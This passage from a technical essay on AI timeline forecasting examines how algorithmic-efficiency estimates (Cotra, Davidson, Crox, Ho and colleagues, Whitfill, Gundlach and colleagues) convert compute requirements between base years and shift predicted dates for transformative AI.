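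Alexander blames the choice of evidence, arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy target and that progress at the frontier is faster. Erdil and Besiroglu's results only partly support this, since they found a halving time of 7 to 8 months even near AlexNet's level of accuracy. But he is right that Cotra's source contributed more to the error than her adjustment of it. For the medium-horizon anchor, her 2020–2025 factor is 32 times smaller than an eight-month halving time implies. Had she used Hernandez and Brown's 16 months unchanged, it would still have been 13 times too small. Her cautious adjustment accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4.

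That caution was reasonable and still is, because the eight-month rate comes from measuring how well language models predict text, which is another narrow task with a clear score that many groups work on directly. If progress on a transformative task is slower than progress on tasks like these, the eight-month rate is too fast for it. Lengthening eight months in the same proportions as Cotra lengthened 16 gives a halving time of 12 to 21 months. The 2020–2025 factor is then between 7 and 32, and her medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 2020-FLOP falls to between 9e32 and 4e33 2025-FLOP.

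## Davidson's 2022 baseline and its 2025 revision

Cotra's halving times stay the same however many people work on algorithms. In 2023 Davidson replaced them with a model in which algorithms improve faster when developers put more into research. He built it to study "takeoff speed", measured by the time between AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. The model also predicts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which he defines as AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can. With his best-guess settings, AI becomes able to automate the whole economy around 2040.

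### Research effort instead of a halving time

Davidson borrowed his treatment of algorithms from growth economics. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the efficiency of algorithms r times. The conversion factor then depends on research and only indirectly on time:

conversion factor = (total research by the later year ÷ total research by the earlier year)^r

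If total research grows at a steady rate, efficiency grows r times as fast, and algorithms have a constant halving time again.

Davidson estimated r from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time is equivalent to growth of 52% a year, compounded continuously. The economist Tamay Besiroglu's counts of computer vision researchers who had published papers, adjusted for salaries, suggested that research inputs grew by about 20% a year. Dividing 52 by 20 gives an r of roughly 2.5. Davidson then halved it to 1.25 to match Cotra, who had assumed about half the measured rate of progress. He also saw a reason to raise r, since some improvements save more in large training runs than in small ones.

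If total research grows by 20% a year, an r of 1.25 gives a factor of 3.5 between 2020 and 2025. That is within the range of 2.7 to 5.7 implied by Cotra's halving times, so Davidson's more elaborate method changes the result very little for these years. The uncertainty about r matters more, because Davidson allowed values from 0.8 to 5, which give five-year factors of 2.2 and 148.

Davidson had some hints that language models were improving faster. People he spoke to thought so, and when he compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, he assumed that better algorithms had made each FLOP three times as effective. The models came out about 15 months apart, so this assumption implies a halving time of nine or ten months. For AGI, he assumed a halving time of about two and a half years.

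Efficiency also doubles faster in his model as AI takes over more of the research. By the time AGI arrives in his simulations, doubling almost always takes less than six months. A conversion factor for the early 2020s therefore can't be applied unchanged to the last years of his forecast.

### A missing step from 2020 to 2022

Davidson started from 1e35 2020-FLOP, the median across all of Cotra's anchors. He multiplied it by ten because he thought AGI would be harder to build than the transformative AI she was forecasting. His report and summary both give the resulting 1e36 as FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but the interactive version of the model, which starts in 2022, gives it as FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

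The base year moved by two years, but the number stayed the same. Davidson either took nothing off for those two years or took off too little to change the rounded number. The table shows how the conversion should have changed it.

| Halving time | 2020–2022 factor | 1e36 2020-FLOP in 2022-FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Davidson's own) | 1.7 | 5.7e35 |
| 2 years | 2 | 5e35 |
| 16 months | 2.8 | 3.5e35 |
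| 8 months | 8 | 1.25e35 |

The first three results still round to 1e36 at the nearest power of ten, so leaving the number unadjusted made little difference at the rates Davidson believed in. With a halving time of eight months, the missing factor of 8 nearly cancels the factor of 10 he added for the difficulty of AGI.

The effect on his dates is modest in either case. Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges, and the median year for full automation was 2043. A more aggressive set of inputs, with a median requirement of 1e31, gave about 2034. The difference implies a delay of roughly two years per OOM, and probably less, because the aggressive set may differ in other ways too. On this estimate, a missing factor of 2 delays the date by about seven months and a missing factor of 8 by less than two years. Davidson thought that halving r delayed AGI by about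 three years. All of these changes are small compared with his uncertainty about full automation, which has a 10th percentile of 2030 and a 90th percentile some time after 2100.

Davidson's median of 2043 is ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's framework, mainly because he assumed a higher ceiling on spending and counted the help that AI would give to AI research. Faster algorithms before AGI-like systems exist account for little of the difference.

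### Two forecasts with nearby base years

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, also from 2023, is the interactive forecast whose base year could be either 2022 or 2023. It took its rate of algorithmic progress from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image recognition. After the one-third reduction based on the staff poll, that rate is about 0.27 OOM a year, a halving time of 13 or 14 months. The one-year uncertainty about the base year therefore changes a converted forecast by a factor of 1.9.

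Matthew Barnett, another forecaster of AI progress, put his median for transformative AI at about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude (OOM). If his distribution is roughly bell-shaped, he gave about a one-in-three chance that the true requirement was outside the range from 1e29 to 1e35. Moving his base year back to 2022 raises the median to 1.4e32 if the required compute halves every two years, and to 2.8e32 if it halves every eight months. The larger increase is 0.45 OOM, or 15% of one standard deviation, and would change his probability that any given training run is big enough by at most six percentage points.

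Converting back three years to 2020 matters more. Barnett's median becomes 2.3e33 2020-FLOP if algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every eight months, or 2.8e32 if halving takes two years. Cotra's overall median is still 40 to 350 times higher, so Barnett expected a lower requirement even after accounting for better algorithms between 2020 and 2023.

The forecast dates also depend heavily on growth after the base year. Barnett gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030, while the aggressive version of Davidson's model gave full automation about a 28% chance. The aggressive version's median requirement is 1 OOM lower, but that accounts for only part of the gap.

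### What changed in 2025

John Crox revised Davidson's model in 2025, using newer data from Epoch AI. His two main changes were to the growth rates and the requirement.

In the original model, the effective compute of the largest training run grew about 2.5 times a year at first. Crox raised this to about 12 times a year by combining fourfold growth in physical compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, the latter taken from the language-model estimate by Ho and colleagues. Crox described the new pace as about five times faster, which is the ratio of 12 to 2.5. Arrival dates depend on the growth rate in OOM per year, which rose from 0.40 to 1.08, or 2.7 times.

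Algorithms account for slightly more than half of that increase. The original settings imply that efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.25 a year and physical compute by a factor of about 2. Raising the efficiency factor to 3 adds 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, and raising the compute factor to 4 adds 0.30.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, fits Davidson's model poorly. Crox kept Davidson's r at 1.25, so to match that rate he had to assume much faster growth in research inputs, by a factor of 2.4 each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). That is an 80-fold increase over five years, which is hard to believe for the number of researchers, though the model also counts the compute they use for experiments. Keeping research growth at 20% a year would instead require an r of about 5.5, above the top of Davidson's range.

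The other change was to estimate the requirement from existing AI systems. Crox judged that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that training them took the equivalent of about 1e27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% of tasks would take 6 OOM more compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox arrived at 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which is 1/5,000 of Davidson's figure and close to Barnett's when both use the same base year. Crox supported the 2.5% judgement with tests and interviews, and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

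| Requirement (2022-FLOP) | Initial growth in effective compute | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 2.5 times a year | 2040 |
| 1e36 | 12 times a year | late 2034 |
| 2e32 | 2.5 times a year | 2032 |
| 2e32 | 12 times a year | late 2028 |

Changing the requirement alone moves the date by eight years, and changing the growth rates alone moves it by five to six years. Changing both moves it by about eleven years, less than the sum, because a smaller gap to the requirement leaves less time for faster growth to make a difference.

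Crox's headline date of around 2030 is an average over three scenarios. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, in 2026 in the aggressive one and around 2035 in the conservative one. Growth in algorithmic efficiency slows from 3x a year to about 2.25x in the central scenario and stays at 1.5x in the conservative one.

### Why Alexander's totals are different

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's forecast was too late. His table compares what forecasters expected with what Epoch AI measured. It lists total growth of 3.6 and 10.7 times a year, but Crox's text gives 2.5 and 12.

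The two higher totals differ because Alexander multiplies threefold algorithmic progress by 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, while Crox multiplies it by fourfold growth. Alexander's rounded factors, 3.6 and 3.0, give 10.8, which matches the total of 10.7 within rounding.

The lower total is harder to explain. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson both expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. He gives the same figure for measured growth in physical compute, so one of the two may be a slip, or the match may be a coincidence. Dividing 3.6 by the 1.3-fold algorithmic progress he attributes to them leaves 2.8 for physical compute, which is a plausible summary of forecasts whose growth rates change over time. In Davidson's model, growth is slow at first, then surges after companies and governments "wake up" to what AI could earn.

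| Forecast or measurement | Physical compute | Algorithms | Total per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, medium-horizon anchor, after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| Davidson, starting settings | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Davidson, early in the surge | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| Alexander's total for both forecasters | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| Crox's revision | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1.08 |
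| Alexander's measured total | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 1.03 |

The rows for Cotra and Davidson are calculated from their stated growth rates, before any help from AI research. Forecasts of physical growth range from 1.9 to 3.3 times a year, compared with a measured 3.6, while forecasts of algorithmic progress range from 1.25 to 1.4 times a year, compared with a measured 3.0.

Alexander's physical total includes the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027. If they didn't compensate by using more chips, the physical total would fall from 3.6 to about 2.6 times a year, and the overall total from 10.7 to 7.7.

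Alexander also writes that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gives AGI in 2030, which he credits to better figures for compute growth and algorithmic progress. Crox's results don't support that explanation, because the model gives late 2034 when both growth rates are corrected and the requirement stays at 1e36. It gives 2030 or earlier only with the 5,000-fold cut in the requirement as well, and that cut rests on a judgement about what AI could do in 2024.

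### From growth rates to dates

A simple rule connects these growth rates to dates. Suppose that the largest training run has effective compute C today, that C grows by g OOM a year, and that AGI requires R. After t years the run has reached log C + g × t, with logarithms to base ten. Setting this equal to log R gives

years to arrival = (log R − log C) ÷ g = remaining OOM ÷ OOM gained per year

C and R must have the same base year. Davidson uses this rule in a rough version of his calculation, in which crossing a gap of 4 OOM at 0.5 OOM a year takes eight years.

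The rule assumes constant growth, so comparing it with Crox's four results shows how much that assumption matters. The largest run of 2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude below 1e36 and 7.8 below 2e32.

| Requirement | OOM per year | Date from the rule | Date from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 0.40 | 2051 | 2040 |
| 1e36 | 1.08 | 2033 | late 2034 |
| 2e32 | 0.40 | 2042 | 2032 |
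| 2e32 | 1.08 | 2029 | late 2028 |

With fast growth, the rule's date is within about two years of the full model's. It is about ten years too late when growth is slow, because the rule leaves out the surge in spending and AI's help with research. In the second row, the full model gives the later date, probably because it limits any one training run to 10% of the world's computing power.

The rule can also be used to estimate roughly the effect of each growth rate separately. Starting from 1e36 and the original settings, faster algorithms alone would move the rule's date from 2051 to 2037, and faster physical growth alone would move it to 2038 or 2039. Either change would move the full model's date by less, since that date starts at 2040.

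For a requirement stated in 2020-FLOP, the rate of algorithmic progress enters the rule twice. Let a be algorithmic progress and p the growth of physical compute, both in OOM a year, and let B be the physical FLOP of the largest run in 2025. Then

years after 2025 = (log R − log B − 5a) ÷ (a + p)

The 5a in the numerator converts the requirement from 2020 to 2025 algorithms, and the a in the denominator is progress after 2025. Because the two terms cover different years, they don't count the same progress twice, as converting both a requirement and a budget would.

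The next table applies the formula to Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 2020-FLOP. It assumes a 2025 budget of 1e27 FLOP, fourfold yearly growth in physical compute, and no limit on total algorithmic progress.

| Halving time, 2020–2025 | Halving time after 2025 | Remaining OOM in 2025 | OOM per year | Years after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 6.7 | 0.75 | 8.9 |
| 8 months | 2 years | 5.2 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
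| 2 years | 8 months | 6.7 | 1.05 | 6.4 |
| 8 months | 8 months | 5.2 | 1.05 | 5.0 |

Converting the requirement at the faster rate saves two years, using the faster rate after 2025 saves two and a half, and doing both saves four. Updating the 2020 figure but keeping the old rate for the future captures only about half of the change. The rate matters even more when physical compute grows slowly. If it grew by 0.27 OOM a year, the pace that Cotra's assumptions imply after 2025, the same switch from two years to eight months would save almost nine years.

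Only future algorithmic progress affects the forecast date when a forecaster measures the distance from current systems, as Crox did. To convert the training compute of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 to 2022-FLOP, he multiplied about 3e25 physical FLOP by about 17, which is roughly what threefold yearly progress gives over two and a half years. A slower rate of past progress would have given a smaller multiplier and a lower requirement, but the distance between Llama 3.1 and the requirement would still be 5.3 OOM.

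This makes his 2032 result inconsistent, because it combines a requirement that assumes algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2022 with a model in which they improve only about 1.25 times a year. At the slower rate, the multiplier for Llama 3.1 would be less than 2 and the requirement would be about 2e31, a tenth of the one he used. Someone who accepts his view of the 2024 systems but thinks algorithmic progress is slow should therefore expect full automation somewhat before 2032.

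## The eight-month estimate for language models

Crox took his estimate of threefold yearly progress from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, the usual source of the eight-month halving time. They adapted Erdil and Besiroglu's method from images to text. The study has two versions with different results, and its first author has since accepted that one objection to the method may be serious.

### What the study measures

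A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. Its loss is low if it assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ho and colleagues collected about 400 models from some 200 papers, with each model scored on at least one of three standard tests: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The two WikiText tests share the same test articles, so the three tests use only two bodies of text. The researchers needed each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, and had all four for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They kept at most three models from any one paper, which left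 fewer than 200 for the main analysis.

The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning, from prompting a model to reason step by step, and from adding a search procedure. Ho and colleagues excluded models that had learned from a larger "teacher" model. Anyone who thinks post-training has also lowered the compute requirement for transformative AI needs a larger conversion factor than this study's.

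Small errors in the scores matter a lot because loss falls slowly as computation grows. In the first version's fit, doubling the computation lowers loss by only about 3%, and a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Cleaning up the test text differently can also change perplexity by about 10%. In one older network, switching from whole words to pieces of words cut perplexity by about 30%, as much as three years of progress. Ho and colleagues expect most such differences to act as noise, but say the switch to word pieces may exaggerate progress from about 2018.

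They checked some of these problems in the conference version. Allowing for vocabulary size shortened their preferred halving time only from 6.1 to 5.5 months. About 13% of the models had trained on the test text, a serious flaw in a study of prediction. But when they kept only the models that had seen the training text and not the test text, the halving time was 5.7 months.

### From a scaling law to a halving time

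The starting point is the formula from the 2022 analysis that showed how to balance network size against training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The other two terms are the loss added by a finite network and finite text, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

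Ho and colleagues then supposed that better algorithms make a network behave as if it were larger and had read more. They multiplied N and D by exponentials in time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a × (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × (Y − Y₀))

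where a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D. Fitting this equation to the models gives values for α, β, a and b, and the growth rates follow by division. Effective data double when e^(g_D × T_D) = 2, so

T_D = ln 2 / g_D = (β/b) × ln 2

and in the same way T_N = (α/a) × ln 2.

Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D. Effective compute is therefore 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which grows at the rate g_N + g_D. Since each doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, the doubling times combine as

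1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_C is the doubling time of effective compute, or equally the halving time of the compute requirement.

In the first version, the coefficients for the network are α = 0.068 and a = 0.004, so effective size takes 11.8 years to double. For the text, they are β = 0.040 and b = 0.036, so effective data double in 9.2 months. Together they give a doubling time of 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of many refits to resampled data.

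Nearly all of the measured progress therefore comes from using text better rather than from using parameters better. That split is uncertain, because in the first version neither a nor b differs reliably from zero by itself; a refit with a higher a tends to have a lower b. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the study's first author, reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split, while the total stayed much steadier. Only the total matters for a conversion factor. The method also can't separate better algorithms from cleaner text, since both let a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

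Adding the two growth rates doesn't guarantee that the extra effective compute is split optimally between network size (N) and training text (D). Ho and colleagues therefore also calculated how much a doubling of compute would lower the loss if developers split it optimally, and then how long algorithmic progress took to lower the loss by the same amount. The result in the first version was 8.6 months, close enough to the 8.4 months from adding the rates that the shortcut seems harmless.

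### Why the reference year drops out

A reader who wants to convert a 2020 requirement may wonder which year's algorithms Y₀ stands for. It makes no difference. Moving Y₀ from 2012 to 2020 multiplies each penalty by a constant, and the fit absorbs the constants into A and B. The factor between any two years is

e^((g_N + g_D) × (later year − earlier year))

and Y₀ cancels. With an eight-month halving time, the factor is 181 for 2020–2025 and also for 2013–2018. This follows from the assumption that the rate never changes, so it isn't evidence that the two periods were alike.

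Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in the rate of progress. They added a variable equal to 0 for models published before a chosen year and 1 for later ones, so that the halving time could differ between the two periods. They tried cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but warned that the test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

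That leaves the years after 2020 poorly covered. If progress did speed up, a single rate fitted to 2012–2023 is too slow for those years, and the test provides little evidence of how much too slow. The data also stop in 2023, so any factor for 2020–2025 relies on extrapolation for the last two years.

### Two versions of the result

The paper first appeared in March 2024, and a revised version was presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year. Each version gives one estimate from a preferred model and another that pools several models. The last two columns convert the halving times into factors for 2020–2025.

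| Version and estimate | Median halving time | Interval | Factor at the median | Range over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred model | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months (95%) | 141 | 1.3–4.0 OOM |
| First version, ten best fits | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months (95%) | 207 | 1.0–12.0 OOM |
| Conference version, preferred model | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 months (90%) | 914 | 1.6–5.5 OOM |
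| Conference version, pooled models | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 months (90%) | 256 | 0.8–10.6 OOM |

Both abstracts give "approximately every 8 months", although the preferred model's median fell by more than two months between the two versions. The abstract's figure implies a factor of 181 and the conference version's preferred model implies 914, so two forecasts that cite the same paper can differ by 0.7 orders of magnitude.

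In the revision, Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected errors, which shortened the medians slightly. They also changed how they pooled their fits. The first version used the ten fits that best predicted language models left out of the fitting, and several of these could be near copies of one equation with different settings. The conference version used one fit for each form of equation, so the pool reflects disagreement about which form is right. This is the better practice, and it is one reason the pooled interval became wider.

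The conference version gives 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval in its results section but as a 90% interval in its abstract and an appendix. The 90% label is almost certainly right, because a footnote gives wider limits of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same estimate, alongside the first version's 95% figures. A chart legend also swaps the two medians, giving 6.1 months for the pooled models and 7.5 for the preferred one.

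Other accounts of the study report its interval inconsistently. Epoch AI's web summary still gives the first version's interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho's later essay gives the result as a factor of 3 per year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Those limits correspond to halving times of about 20 and 2 months, which match the conference abstract's "2 to 22 months" after rounding, but the abstract's range was a 90% interval.

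The revision also reduced the estimated compute saving from the 2022 rebalancing of network size and training text. Between the first version and the conference version, the estimate fell from 1.75-fold to 1.25-fold for a model the size of GPT-2, and from fourfold to 1.6-fold for one the size of PaLM. The rebalancing is one of the few well-known improvements that clearly fall between 2020 and 2025, so under the lower figures, other improvements must account for more of the progress assumed for those years.

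### What the intervals do to a 2020 requirement

The estimate's interval runs from 5 to 14 months. At 5 months, the 2020–2025 factor is 4,096 (3.6 OOM), and at 14 months it is 20 (1.3 OOM). Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3e34 2020-FLOP then falls to between 7e30 and 1.5e33 2025-FLOP.

At the slow end of the conference version's pooled interval, 22.5 months, the factor is only 6.3, or 0.8 OOM. Cotra's fastest halving time, two years, gives 5.7, so even an unusually pessimistic reading of the language-model data implies slightly faster progress than her most optimistic rate. The wider 95% interval, which ends at 24.6 months, includes two years but not her other rates of 3 and 3.5 years. This doesn't refute her rates, because she was forecasting progress on a transformative task and had reasons to expect it to be slower, but those reasons have to explain nearly all of the difference.

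The fast end isn't credible, because a halving time of 1.7 months would cut compute requirements by a factor of 4e10 over five years. Cotra's requirement would then have fallen to 7e23 FLOP by 2025, less than a third of the compute Google used to train PaLM in 2022. Ho and colleagues were also sceptical of the fastest rates and said they included them for transparency.

The result also depends on how training data is counted. The main analysis uses the number of distinct tokens, but many older models were trained on the same text dozens of times. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation with the total number of tokens, and again with repeated text counting for less each time. In the conference version, the four alternatives gave medians between 1.7 and 5.8 months. One of them had a 95% interval that extended below zero, so it was consistent with no algorithmic improvement. The researchers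 preferred distinct tokens because total tokens overstate the value of repetition, and because they didn't know how often text had been repeated in training about 100 of the models.

Algorithms did improve. When Ho and colleagues removed progress from their equations, the error in predicting left-out models rose by about a third. The evidence for any particular rate of improvement is much weaker.

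### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues also extended their trend over 2014 to 2023. They found that advances in pretraining algorithms had improved performance as much as using 22,000 times more compute would have. They estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

The figure of 22,000 comes from compounding the pooled halving time of 7.5 months over nine years. It is very sensitive to the halving time used. The first version's preferred 8.4 months gives about 7,400, and the conference version's 6.1 months gives about 210,000.

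Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a 22,000-fold saving in compute, or even a 10,000-fold one. They reasonably explain that observing such a saving would have required someone to train a very large model with 2014 methods, and early researchers didn't have the compute. But they also say that their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 critique of such estimates, argues that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of the method, because some improvements help only large models.

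The paper's appendix contains some direct comparisons. Ho and colleagues picked a model, found later ones with about the same perplexity, and measured how fast the required computation fell. In the conference version, the halving times were 11.7 months for models matching Megatron-LM, a large 2019 model, and 16.6 months for models matching ALiBi, a later transformer. Over five years, these rates reduce the computation by factors of 35 and 12. The first version also included comparisons with GPT-2 and Gopher, which gave halving times of 5.9 and 6.9 months, but the revision left them out.

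Ho and colleagues preferred their statistical model because each comparison rests on a handful of language models and the result depends heavily on the target. Still, the comparisons cover roughly 2019 to 2023, much closer to the years that forecasters need to convert, and those that remained after the revision give rates of progress about half that of the preferred model or lower.

A conversion from 2020 should not count the gain from the transformer, because Cotra's 2020 algorithms already include it. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which computation would have to grow under older designs to match it. Their estimate in the conference version is 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Dividing the nine-year gain of 22,000 by 9.6 leaves about 2,300, which gives a halving time of 9.7 months and a 2020–2025 factor of about 74 instead of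 256. This adjustment is crude because it assumes that all other improvements arrived steadily.

### Whitfill's objection

The equation contains an assumption that is plainly false, which is that everyone publishing in the same year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the rate. Whitfill simplifies the problem by treating the network as unlimited and E as zero, so that only the data term remains, and then takes logarithms:

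ln L = ln B − β × ln D − b × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

The new term ε is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so Ho and colleagues' equation omits it. The omission is a problem because ε is related to the amount of training data, which developers choose after seeing how well their algorithms work.

If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, perhaps because both depend on good engineering, the fit will attribute to data a reduction in loss that is partly due to better algorithms. The estimate of β will then be too high, so the estimated rate of progress, b/β, will be too low.

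A company with better algorithms may instead lead the market with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more, while a rival compensates for worse algorithms with a huge dataset. Data then look less useful than they are, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high. Whitfill's theorem is that, under mild conditions, the bias in the rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and ln D.

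To roughly gauge the size of the bias, Whitfill used experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed. These give a β of about 0.37, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 0.04. If b is right and β should be nine times larger, the rate of progress is overstated ninefold. An eight-month halving time would become six years, and the 2020–2025 factor would fall from 181 to about 1.8, lower than anything Cotra assumed. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

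Those other reasons must account for most of the gap, because selection can't explain all of it under Whitfill's own formulas. When selection lowers the estimate of β, it also raises the estimate of b by the error in β times the yearly growth rate of training data. If the error in β were 0.33, the true b would be 0.036 minus 0.33 times that growth rate. This is negative if training sets grew by more than about 11% a year, and they grew far faster, from about a million words in Penn Treebank to over a trillion tokens for the largest models of 2022. The ninefold correction would therefore imply that algorithms were getting worse, which is implausible.

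A more ordinary explanation is that the two exponents describe different things. The experimental 0.37 applies to loss above the floor E. Ho and colleagues' preferred model sets E to zero, and if loss does flatten towards a floor, leaving the floor out makes the fitted exponent smaller. They doubted this explanation because adding a floor hardly changed their exponents. But the fit put that floor at almost zero for WikiText-103, so the result is only weak evidence against it. They preferred the explanation that most of their models fall in a range of computation where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

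Whitfill's simulations give a better idea of how much selection could matter. They use the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, with invented losses and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The measured rate is 16.5% if the correlation between ε and ln D is 0.5, and 93% if it is −0.5. If these rates are continuously compounded, a true five-year factor of 9.5 would be measured as 2.3 or 105. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ within a year, which Whitfill had to guess, and he warns against taking the sizes too seriously. No one has measured the correlation or established its sign.

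Ho replied in February 2026 in the same Epoch AI essay. He called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code that barely changed the numbers. Ho still thinks that the computation needed falls severalfold each year, because several methods and a few case studies support this.

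The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if the methods were independent. Most of them infer progress from models that companies chose to build, and Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all such estimates. The note recommends running experiments in which researchers assign the computation or the algorithm themselves, or finding an outside event that changed how much computation developers used without changing their algorithms.

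## Why the factor depends on scale and on the years covered

Ho and colleagues inferred a 22,000-fold gain from published results without tracing it to particular inventions. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the total invention by invention, training small language models with and without each one. They came close only by assuming that a few inventions save proportionally more compute as training runs grow. If that is right, a requirement of 3e34 FLOP and a training run of 1e22 FLOP need different conversion factors. An average over 2012–2023 may also be a poor guide to the years after 2020.

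### Undoing one invention at a time

Gundlach and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, f(C), can change with C, the amount of computation the old method uses. Two researchers can therefore compare the same pair of methods at different scales, get different gains and both be right.

The team began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer built from current components. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200, is a very easy target.

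| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking word order | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each attention step, not after it | 1.87 |
| A simpler form of that rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |
| AdamW in place of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |

The gains from separate changes don't multiply. If they did, undoing four of the changes together would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured reduction was a factor of 1.33. For the whole path from the older network design to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the other parts no longer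 fit. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore probably produce too large a conversion factor.

The measured figures are somewhat uncertain. They come from smooth curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7 rather than 1.33, and 5.9 rather than 7.9.

### A gap that widens

The older design is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, so information doesn't have to pass through a long chain of summaries.

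To see how the two designs respond to more computation, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They took 1.9 as the lowest loss any model could reach and fitted a curve to the rest:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster. Setting the two losses equal, with C FLOP for the LSTM and C/f(C) for the transformer, gives

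f(C) = constant × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ constant × C^0.28

so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. At a loss of 5.3 the advantage is 7.9-fold, and at a harder target of 4.4 it is 29-fold.

The curve for a transformer with the four older components has an exponent of 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically the same as 0.093. That is true over the range they tested, but if both curves held from 1e17 to 3e34 FLOP, the difference would make the gain from the four newer components five or six times larger.

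At 2023 budgets, which they put at 1.3e22 FLOP for a typical notable model, they arrive at a total of about 3,360-fold:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7 from the better balance of network size and training text found in 2022
- 2.6 from everything else, mainly a twofold gain, taken from other papers, for "mixture-of-experts" networks, which use only some of their parameters on each token

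The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, a fairly good match for an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experimental runs, which used roughly 1e17 FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, gives a total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930, about twice the later figure.

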